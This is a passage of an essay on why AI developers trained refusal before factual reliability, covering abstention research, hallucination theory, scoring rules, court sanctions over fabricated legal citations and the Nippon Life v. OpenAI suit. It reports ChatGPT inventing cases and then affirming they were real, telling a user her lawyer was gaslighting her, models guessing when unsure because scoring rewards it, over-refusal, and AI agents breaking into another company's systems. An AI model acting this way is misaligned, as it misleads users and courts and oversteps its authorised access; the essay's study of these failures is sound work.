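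Other experiments lost less accuracy. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward that checks replies against retrieved documents. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) taught models about new events. Raising abstention examples from 10% to 50% of the training data increased abstention by nearly 53% and lowered accuracy by 6.2%.

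The *Train for Truth* result also supports the difficulty explanation's prediction that factual reliability should improve when truth becomes easier to check. Automatic retrieval did some of the checking that crowdworkers couldn't do in 2022.

Developers can leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. On the TriviaQA question set, the component let through 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a simple confidence filter, and the error rate among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another question set, it beat the filter but still scored worse than a system that always abstains.

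That failure is typical. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained abstention transfers poorly to new subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode it. A developer of a general chatbot needs abstention to work on every subject.

These results support one of the reasons OpenAI gave in 2022, that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. But Kim and Kim's refusal training had the same kind of side effect, and it was just as large on their tests. Excessive abstention still loses a developer more business than excessive refusal, as in the cost model, because it affects far more ordinary questions.

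### Why models guess what they haven't learned

The best-known theory of fabrication comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as a revision of a September 2025 OpenAI paper. They argue that models first acquire the habit in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and show that this would happen even if the text contained no errors.

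Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are random, plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

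err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total the training data gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. When both are small, the error rate is at least about twice the misjudgement rate. A model that misjudges 10% of the test statements on a subject should therefore get at least about 20% of its own statements on that subject wrong.

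The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test, in which each falsehood has a share of 1/(2|E|). If the model misclassifies a falsehood as valid, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes it at least twice as often as the test contains it. True statements that the model misclassifies as false have a similar effect, because a calibrated model gives low-probability statements about the same total probability as the training data does, and most of that goes to falsehoods, which far outnumber the truths.

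Kalai and colleagues list grammar, spelling and politeness among the things a model can learn as patterns. A person's birthday, by contrast, can't be inferred from anything else, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. They prove that in a simplified setting, the fabrication rate on facts like this should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

This result uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then the next such statement has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state birthdays for new people at about that rate. It has learned that a sentence about a birthday contains a date, so it supplies one, which is almost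 always wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because those appear so often in the data.

The theory fits the most notorious fabrications less well. Authors, publishers and libraries mention the same article or book in many places, so references should rarely appear only once, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. The same puzzle probably applies to invented court cases, since judges cite important cases repeatedly.

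This theory is good evidence that accuracy is harder than refusal. Declining a request for a bomb recipe is largely a pattern a model can learn, as politeness is, while much factual knowledge has no pattern to learn. But the bound describes models straight after pretraining, and later training can get around it by making a model answer "I don't know" where the original text would have given a date. In their summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues say that fabrication is therefore not inevitable, and that a small model can sometimes recognise its limits more easily than a large one. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

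### What the scoring rule rewards

Kalai and colleagues' explanation for why fabrication survives later training is that developers choose between models by their accuracy, which gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. An alternative rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong one, where t is a chosen level of confidence. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

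p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and does better to abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring, the same answer has an expected score of +0.6. Even a random guess at a birthday, with its 1-in-365 chance, beats admitting ignorance.

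Penalties for wrong answers are familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question itself. Without that information, a model cannot distinguish a quiz where guessing is harmless from a request for advice on the load limit of a lift.

OpenAI's own models show how much the rule matters. The percentages below come from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 comparison on SimpleQA. The last two columns apply the formula to those percentages and give points per 100 questions.

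| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores much higher when wrong answers carry any substantial penalty. Both its penalised scores are still below zero, so it would have done better to abstain on every question.

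For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with and without an instruction to guess when unsure. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini looked less accurate than o4-mini because it often declined to guess, answering 16.0% of questions correctly and abstaining on 63.2%. With the instruction, it abstained on only 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

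They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Four leading models answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if it judged that they didn't. The table gives average scores without and then with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
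|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, by ten points for Gemini 3 Pro and thirteen for Grok 4. When the question stated the rule, the safeguard helped every model, with or without a penalty. Stating the penalty by itself, with no new training, also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

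The improvement in accuracy is partly due to the safeguard's design. When the stated rule had no penalty, the safeguard chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so it was unlikely to lose many right answers. The results with a penalty are more informative. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so even in early 2026 leading models answered too often when told that mistakes carried a heavy penalty.

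Open rubrics have practical limits too. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and blaming the whole field's benchmarks is convenient for any one developer. Their arithmetic is still correct and easy to check.

### The structural rebuttal

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this account. They argue that fabrication follows from the transformer, the design behind nearly all chatbots, because a transformer continues patterns in text and has no contact with the world the text describes. When its data barely cover a subject, it detects a weak pattern but can't recognize that a fact is missing, so it fills the gap with something plausible. It also produces "I don't know" by continuing a pattern, when the context resembles earlier examples. On this view,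 better rewards might make it say the phrase more often, but they can't teach it when the phrase is true.

If they are right, difficulty explains almost everything, because no change in a developer's priorities could have made the model itself reliable.

In an experiment on questions about US rivers, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, trained Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, to abstain by replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know". Only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, which they call barely better than chance, and it abstained in 63.7% of the cases where it should have. Its accuracy was 8.6%, compared with 16.7% for the original model.

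They then built an external checker, the Licensing Oracle. It extracts each claim from the model's text, looks it up in a database of 118,047 facts about rivers, and blocks the claim if the database doesn't support it. By their measures, every abstention was appropriate and no false answer got through.

The Gemma result is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It comes from a single run of one small model, and the original was tested on 7,839 questions but the trained version on 17,725. Training the model to recall river facts lowered its accuracy to 8.5%, almost the same figure as after abstention training, so the loss probably came from fine-tuning in general and not from abstention. The comparison with chance is also doubtful, because random abstentions would be appropriate 50% of the time only if half the questions called for abstaining. The experiment also did not test a reward that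 penalises wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues propose.

The checker's perfect precision follows largely from how Ackermann and Emanuilov defined it. They counted an abstention as appropriate when the database did not support the claim, which is also the checker's rule for abstaining. They assumed the system extracted every claim correctly, and they used a database in which another language model had filled in about 15% of the attributes. The checker rejected only half of the claims that contradicted its logical rules.

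One way to test the central claim, that a model has nothing inside it corresponding to ignorance, is to make a model answer the questions it chose to abstain from. If its abstentions were unrelated to whether it could answer correctly, it should do about as well on those questions as on the rest. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) ran this test on Qwen3-8B, using questions to be answered from documents. The model was right 53.84% of the time when it chose to answer and 10.94% of the time when forced to answer questions it had abstained from.

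Those abstentions reflect whether the documents contained an answer, which is easier to judge than whether one remembers it correctly. But Kalai and colleagues' figures for GPT-5-mini allow a similar test when the model relies on recall. When the model was free to abstain, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. When they told it to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions but gained only about 6 points of accuracy, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. The model could evidently separate questions it was likely to get right from questions it wasn't.

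Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case about guarantees. Nobody has trained a model to abstain without error, and the poor results on unfamiliar subjects suggest that abstention is partly a learned habit, as they argue. Supplying outside knowledge also worked far better than fine-tuning in their experiments. When they gave relevant passages to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, another Google model, its accuracy on the river questions rose from 50.1% to 89.5%.

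Ackermann and Emanuilov's checker also helps to explain why OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a filter for harmful content but no similar check on facts. A filter for threats or sexual content works on any subject, but a fact-checker like theirs needs a reliable database for each subject, and they covered only rivers and, in a smaller test, the influences of philosophers. In 2022, OpenAI could not have bought or built databases covering everything users might ask about.

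### How much the difficulty explains

Refusal is ahead of accuracy mostly because it is easier to train. A few hundred reusable examples can teach a model to refuse blunt requests, while knowing more facts takes more data, a larger model or a search tool, and the model will always lack some facts. Even a developer indifferent to publicity would probably have made faster progress on refusal.

Difficulty explains less of the lag in abstention. Crude abstention, like crude refusal, is easy to train, and both make a model decline many questions it should answer. Developers released models that refused too much and fixed them later, but were slower to accept models that said "I don't know" too much. An instruction in the prompt moved GPT-5-mini from abstaining on most questions to answering nearly all of them, so developers have some control over this behaviour. Google's quick shift from guessing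 to abstaining also suggests this.

The timing of the research supports difficulty somewhat more than incentives as the explanation. Most of the reinforcement-learning experiments on abstention date from 2025 and 2026 and use small models, so they don't prove that OpenAI could have trained good abstention into ChatGPT in 2022. But researchers may have worked on abstention late either because it was hard or because nobody was rewarding them for it.

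The choice of scoring rule can't be purely technical, because the threshold t expresses how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns a developer v, a wrong one costs it w, and an "I don't know" costs it a. The developer gains from an answer only if the chance that it is right exceeds

(w − a) / (v + w)

In the cost model above, which uses invented figures, a fabrication cost the developer five cents on average. If an abstention also costs five cents, the threshold is zero and the developer does best with a model that always guesses. With more blame and a higher cost per case, a fabrication costs $5, and the threshold rises to 98% if a right answer is worth five cents. The training methods are the same in both cases, and only the developer's losses differ. A user who relies on a wrong answer may lose far more than either sum.

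"Incentive" therefore has two meanings here. Kalai and colleagues mean the rewards that shape a model's behaviour, while the commercial explanation concerns the profits that shape a company's. Both kinds of incentive are involved when a company decides which score to improve. No single developer controls the public leaderboards, and a developer that on its own adopted the two-answer safeguard would have fallen behind on accuracy, as all four models did. But developers write their own internal tests, and at least one large developer has reported a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Kalai and colleagues cite this score from the system card of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

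OpenAI's usual metrics rewarded caution on harmful requests but penalised it on factual questions. Harm is easier to recognise than falsehood, but that doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the company expected an unnecessary "I don't know" to hurt it more than a wrong answer would.

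## Court sanctions for fabricated legal citations

When a court punishes someone for citing a case that a chatbot invented, the penalty falls on the lawyer or litigant who filed the citation. The developer isn't a party to the lawsuit and pays nothing. Court filings are still a good place to study the consequences of fabrication, because the other side usually has a lawyer whose job includes looking up the cited cases. In the cost model, the chance that someone notices a fabrication is therefore unusually high in court, while the chance that the developer is blamed is close to zero.

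### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

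Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes the prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the statute of limitations, and it replied with general statements and no cases. He then told it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up". Schwartz needed the model to abstain by replying that it had no such case to cite. He had asked for nothing that called for refusal.

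ChatGPT invented six of the opinions in the brief. Castel examined three attributed to federal courts, which had real judges' names and plausible docket numbers. He called the legal analysis in one, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, "gibberish". The opinion starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Another, Petersen v. Iran Air, confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent.

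The lawyers hardly checked the citations. Schwartz looked for the full text of Varghese, couldn't find it, and kept quiet. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that Varghese existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it only for style and looked up none of the cases.

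Avianca's lawyers reported on March 15, 2023 that they could not find most of the cases. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them, and the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They did not admit what they had done until May 25. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, partly because they made false and misleading statements to him. He wrote that "the record now would look quite different" if they had told the truth when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases.

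Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. They also had to send letters about the sanctions to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of an opinion ChatGPT had generated. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, so it bore the cost of exposing the fakes. Castel did not discuss whether OpenAI bore any responsibility. He wrote that there is nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool.

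### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known list of such decisions. He includes a case if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI tool made up, and discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion. He accepts tips from readers and describes the list as unfinished. He has also built an automated citation checker from the list, so he has some stake in the problem getting attention, but anyone can look up the court decisions he cites.

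The number of cases on the list has grown almost fifteenfold since June 2025. The two 2025 counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin, and the latest from Vaquill (2026), a company blog.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
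| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Charlotin added cases to his database nearly twice as fast after December 2025, and the pace then levelled off at about five a day. A busy month may only mean that he caught up on old decisions, because these figures track when he added cases rather than when courts decided them. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are from the United States. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the database had 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, more than the 526 for all of 2025. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), a separate list, includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

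None of these figures is a rate. The number of listed cases depends on several things at once:

listed cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a fabrication × chance that a court identifies it × chance that the list includes it

Suppose that in one year people file 100,000 documents written with AI, 1% contain an invented case, and courts identify a tenth of those. A complete list of the identified documents would have 100 entries. Suppose that the next year people file 400,000 such documents, 0.5% contain an invented case, and courts identify a fifth of those. The list would gain 400 entries, four times as many as the year before, even though the tools invented cases half as often.

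The use of AI in court filings has grown. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two recent studies in which detection software or similar methods flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. These figures help estimate how many filings use AI, which is needed to calculate how often such filings contain fabricated citations, but they leave out lawyers, and the flags can be wrong.

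eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, since in that case one would expect people to have found many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. But a case enters the database only if a court identified the problem in its decision. If a judge in 2023 missed an invented precedent, there is no decision for Charlotin to find later, however good detection has become since. The lack of old cases is therefore what one would expect under either explanation.

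Measuring a hallucination rate requires asking a tool a known number of questions and checking every answer. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), did this for specialised legal research tools and found that they hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These tools look up documents before answering, so access to real sources did not eliminate hallucinations.

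According to Legal Reader, the legal services company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors from the database that had reached the courts. It found that 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A program that only checked whether each cited case existed would miss nearly half of these errors.

### Rising penalties

The earliest cases in the database predate the Mata decision, and some are from outside the United States. In April 2023, Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais (about $500) for submitting a "fable" he had written with ChatGPT as his request to join a case. The court held that such requests had no place in electoral proceedings and that he was litigating in bad faith.

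In May 2023, the Court of Appeal of Western Australia decided Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions. Nash represented himself and argued that the court could transfer criminal proceedings to a court in another state. The judges found that the authorities he cited for this "do not exist; they are fictitious". They dismissed his appeal for lack of merit but imposed no penalty. They suspected he had used "an artificial intelligence program such as Chat GPT" but did not establish which one, if any.

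A court that wanted to blame a developer would often not know which one to blame. Charlotin names the tool in only two of the five listed incidents up to and including Mata. In the other three, the AI program is unidentified or merely implied.

Penalties have since become much heavier, at least for people who repeat the offence. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case, Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, and while that matter was pending he filed a third document with another invented case. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself.

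In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the money was for the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, and that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect it directly. The client probably suffered the greater loss, though he had relied on the lawyer to write the brief competently.

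Courts have also penalised people who did not write the false citations. In the LiveVideo litigation in New York, a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written or read. One brief still contained a line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) reports that the court made the lawyer and his client jointly liable for a penalty in September 2025. The penalty was for other misconduct, including the improper purpose of the lawsuit, and the AI drafting was used only as evidence of the lawyer's neglect. In June 2026, after more filings with invented cases, the judge granted the other side's request for sanctions in full.

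In May 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco fined and reprimanded a senior partner over a subordinate's invented citations and ordered the partner to take training, the Swedish business site Realtid reports in *OpenAI slår ifrån sig*. Sanctions and costs in an Oregon case came to $109,700. A Louisiana order from May 2026 concerned a brief written with Claude, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI's products.

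| Case | Who filed the material | Outcome | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian electoral case, April 2023 | Lawyer | Fine of 2,604 reais | The lawyer |
| Nash, Western Australia, May 2023 | Self-represented litigant | Appeal dismissed | No penalty |
| Scott, Maine, June 2023 | Self-represented litigant | Case dismissed, fees and costs | The litigant |
| Mata, New York, June 2023 | Two lawyers | $5,000 penalty | The lawyers and their firm |
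| LiveVideo, New York, September 2025 | Lawyer | Financial penalty, partly on other grounds | The lawyer and his client |
| Flycatcher, New York, February and October 2026 | Lawyer | Default judgment, then $38,877.59 | The client lost the case, the lawyer paid the fees |
| San Francisco, May 2026 | Junior lawyer | Fine, reprimand and training | The senior partner |

Large penalties are unusual. LawDistrict's total for recorded monetary sanctions is just over $1.15 million, which would average about $1,000 across the 1,100 US cases from January 2025 to June 2026. Legal Reader notes that courts have responded to similar errors with anything from a warning to substantial fines or suspension. In 60% of the US cases the person responsible had no lawyer, and judges may hesitate to fine somebody who didn't know that a chatbot could invent a case.

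### Why the signer is responsible

American federal courts usually base these sanctions on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. When lawyers or people representing themselves file a document, they certify that its legal arguments are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A fake opinion is not existing law, as Castel points out, and a lawyer who hasn't read a case can't claim to have inquired into it.

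Rule 11 allows a court to sanction "any attorney, law firm, or party" that broke the rule or was responsible for the violation. A chatbot's developer is normally none of these, so a judge could not use Rule 11 to fine the developer, even if the judge thought the chatbot was badly designed.

The duty to check also makes the tool's quality nearly irrelevant. Failla held that the Flycatcher lawyer would have broken the rule just by citing cases he hadn't read, regardless of how the false ones got into his brief. When American courts sanction a lawyer on their own initiative, as Castel and Failla did, they must generally find that the lawyer acted in bad faith. They therefore examine what the lawyer knew and need not ask what the developer knew or could have prevented.

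This works even more in developers' favour as fabrication becomes better known, because bad publicity about chatbots makes the user look more careless. In 2023 Schwartz could say he had never imagined that ChatGPT could make up a case, though Castel did not accept that this explained what he did after Avianca's warning. By 2026 Failla could fault a lawyer for having known, or having been aware of a high probability, that his way of using AI would produce faulty citations. Publicity about harmful outputs, by contrast, has tended to make the developer look careless.

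The rule is reasonable because looking up a citation takes a few minutes, and Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have done it. The signer, unlike the developer, also knows which statements will go before a judge. But only the developer can prevent the same kind of error for thousands of users at once, and the rule gives it no direct reason to do so.

Courts are extending the duty of those who sign filings. UNC Law Library mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Across the cases above, the consequences fell on the signer, the firm, the supervising partner and the client, but never on the software supplier. The supplier would be affected only if, for instance, law firms started demanding more reliable tools.

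### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), the US subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, seeking compensation for having to answer many chatbot-written filings. Reuters, quoted in The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026), believed it was one of the first cases to accuse a major AI developer of practising law without a licence through a consumer chatbot.

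The dispute began with Graciela Dela Torre, who had sued Nippon Life after it stopped her disability payments. They settled in January 2024. She accepted a payment and gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court closed the case permanently. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that was impossible. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case. The court denied the motion in February 2025, writing that second thoughts were not a valid reason.

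She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. Nippon Life alleges that by March 2026 she had filed 44 motions and other papers in that case with ChatGPT's help, none of which served a legitimate purpose. It also alleges that, as a layperson with hand and elbow problems, she could not have produced so many documents by herself.

One of these filings cites Carr v. Gateway, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina about an arbitration clause. According to Nippon Life, no case with that name and citation exists. The volume and page given belong to a case about unpaid overtime. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with Carr v. Gateway, ChatGPT answered yes and gave the same year, the same page reference and a similar summary. This suggests ChatGPT was the source of the false citation, although asking a model about a case by name may itself prompt it to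 describe one.

Nippon Life makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract by inducing Dela Torre to break it.
- OpenAI aided her abuse of the legal process.
- OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence.

The company wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal assistance and from practising law in Illinois.

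The punitive part is large compared with the loss, but some economists would accept such a ratio. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, a total of $10.3 million for a loss of $300,000 would be right if courts held OpenAI liable in about one in 34 such cases. Nippon Life does not argue this, and nobody knows the true chance, but it may be lower than one in 34 because developers have so far paid for very few of these cases.

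### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" that uses statistics to predict words, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports. On this view, ChatGPT can't practise law or have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. OpenAI also argued that Nippon Life should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI added that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice.

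Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its products. It argued that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also cited OpenAI's account of how a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as acting on what they knew. Nippon Life said this description contradicted the picture of the model as a mere word predictor.

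Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for presenting ChatGPT as good enough to help people in court but too simple to give legal advice. These positions are easier to reconcile than he allows, because a book of legal forms can be very useful to somebody without a lawyer and still have no intentions. The harder question for OpenAI is whether ChatGPT is still like a book when it reads a user's letter, takes her side and drafts her motion. The court had not ruled on the motion when Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026.

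### A missing refusal

Fabrication plays only a small part in Nippon Life's case. The claim of unlicensed practice would be just as strong if every citation had been real, because even an excellent legal adviser needs a licence. Nippon Life faults OpenAI for not prohibiting legal assistance until it changed its terms of use on October 29, 2025. The alleged fault is therefore failing to refuse, and the obvious way to satisfy the injunction would be to train ChatGPT to decline legal questions from Illinois. Many of those refusals would do little good for anyone, such as refusing to explain a landlord's notice to a tenant.

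The other two claims depend more on the content of ChatGPT's answers to Dela Torre. Her lawyer had correctly told her that the case was over. If ChatGPT had given her the same answer, she might never have filed the motion, and Nippon Life would have had no broken contract to sue over. These claims would give OpenAI some reason to make ChatGPT's legal answers more accurate. But training it to refuse legal questions would be easier and protect OpenAI just as well against both claims.

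Lost business is the main argument against refusing. The cost model used an invented figure of five cents for what each unhelpful answer costs the developer. At that price, refusing legal questions to avoid a $10.3 million award makes financial sense only if OpenAI would otherwise face at least one such award per 206 million questions. OpenAI would probably need to lose more than one case before it gave up a popular use of its product.

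Changing the terms of use is much cheaper than training a model to refuse or to be accurate. According to the complaint, OpenAI's new terms prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. The terms help OpenAI blame the user when something goes wrong, but they don't by themselves stop the model from answering. Seven months later, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice" for people without lawyers, which suggests it didn't want them to stop using it for legal help.

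### The direct effect on developers

So far the sanctions have cost chatbot developers nothing directly, and paying the full $1.15 million recorded would have been a minor expense for them. Alphabet lost over 80,000 times that amount in market value on the day of Bard's telescope error.

Nippon Life's suit is a more serious threat. If it won the full $10.3 million it seeks, OpenAI would owe about nine times the total of all recorded sanctions. Spread over the 1,492 US cases in Charlotin's database, that is about $6,900 a case. The cost model starts with an expected cost to the developer of $500 for each fabrication the public notices, and a 7% chance of Nippon Life winning in full would match that figure. But fabrications would cost the developer as much as harmful outputs only if the cost reached $20,000 per noticed fabrication. On these figures, even certain defeat in this case would not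 change which problem a company worked on first. Several such defeats might, or one that led many other companies to sue.

The sanctions may have helped protect developers from such suits. In every order against a lawyer, the court repeats that the person who files a document is responsible for it, and OpenAI argues much the same in its motion. Rule 11 governs what people file in court, however, and Nippon Life relies on other laws, so the orders do not settle the matter. But judges who have spent three years telling lawyers to check their citations may be reluctant to hold a software company responsible for not checking them.

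A dismissal would not necessarily end the threat. Nippon Life sued under an Illinois law from the 1800s that was written for unlicensed individuals, which is why OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is not a "person". Kalish points out that Nippon Life did not use another Illinois law, in place since 1917, that bans corporations from providing legal services. Another plaintiff could use that law, and would also be asking the court to punish OpenAI for giving legal help at all, accurate or not.

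## Lawsuits and regulators that targeted developers over false output

When a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, that person can sue the developer for defamation. Unlike the citation cases, these suits involve no lawyer who signed a document and takes the blame. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had won the best-known American case, Google had lost one in Germany, and two American judges had allowed suits against Google to continue. None of the four rulings awarded damages.

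Lawsuits against developers over false output are rare. In *Large Libel Models*, on his blog at the magazine Reason, the law professor Eugene Volokh counted two recent ones as the eighth and ninth in US courts. American courts have dealt with far more cases involving fabricated citations.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. The real suit contained no such accusation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within about 90 minutes that the claim was false.

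Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In a brief filed with the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), he noted that the court had denied an earlier OpenAI motion in January 2024. But on May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describe her three grounds:

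- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction, he had seen its warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data.
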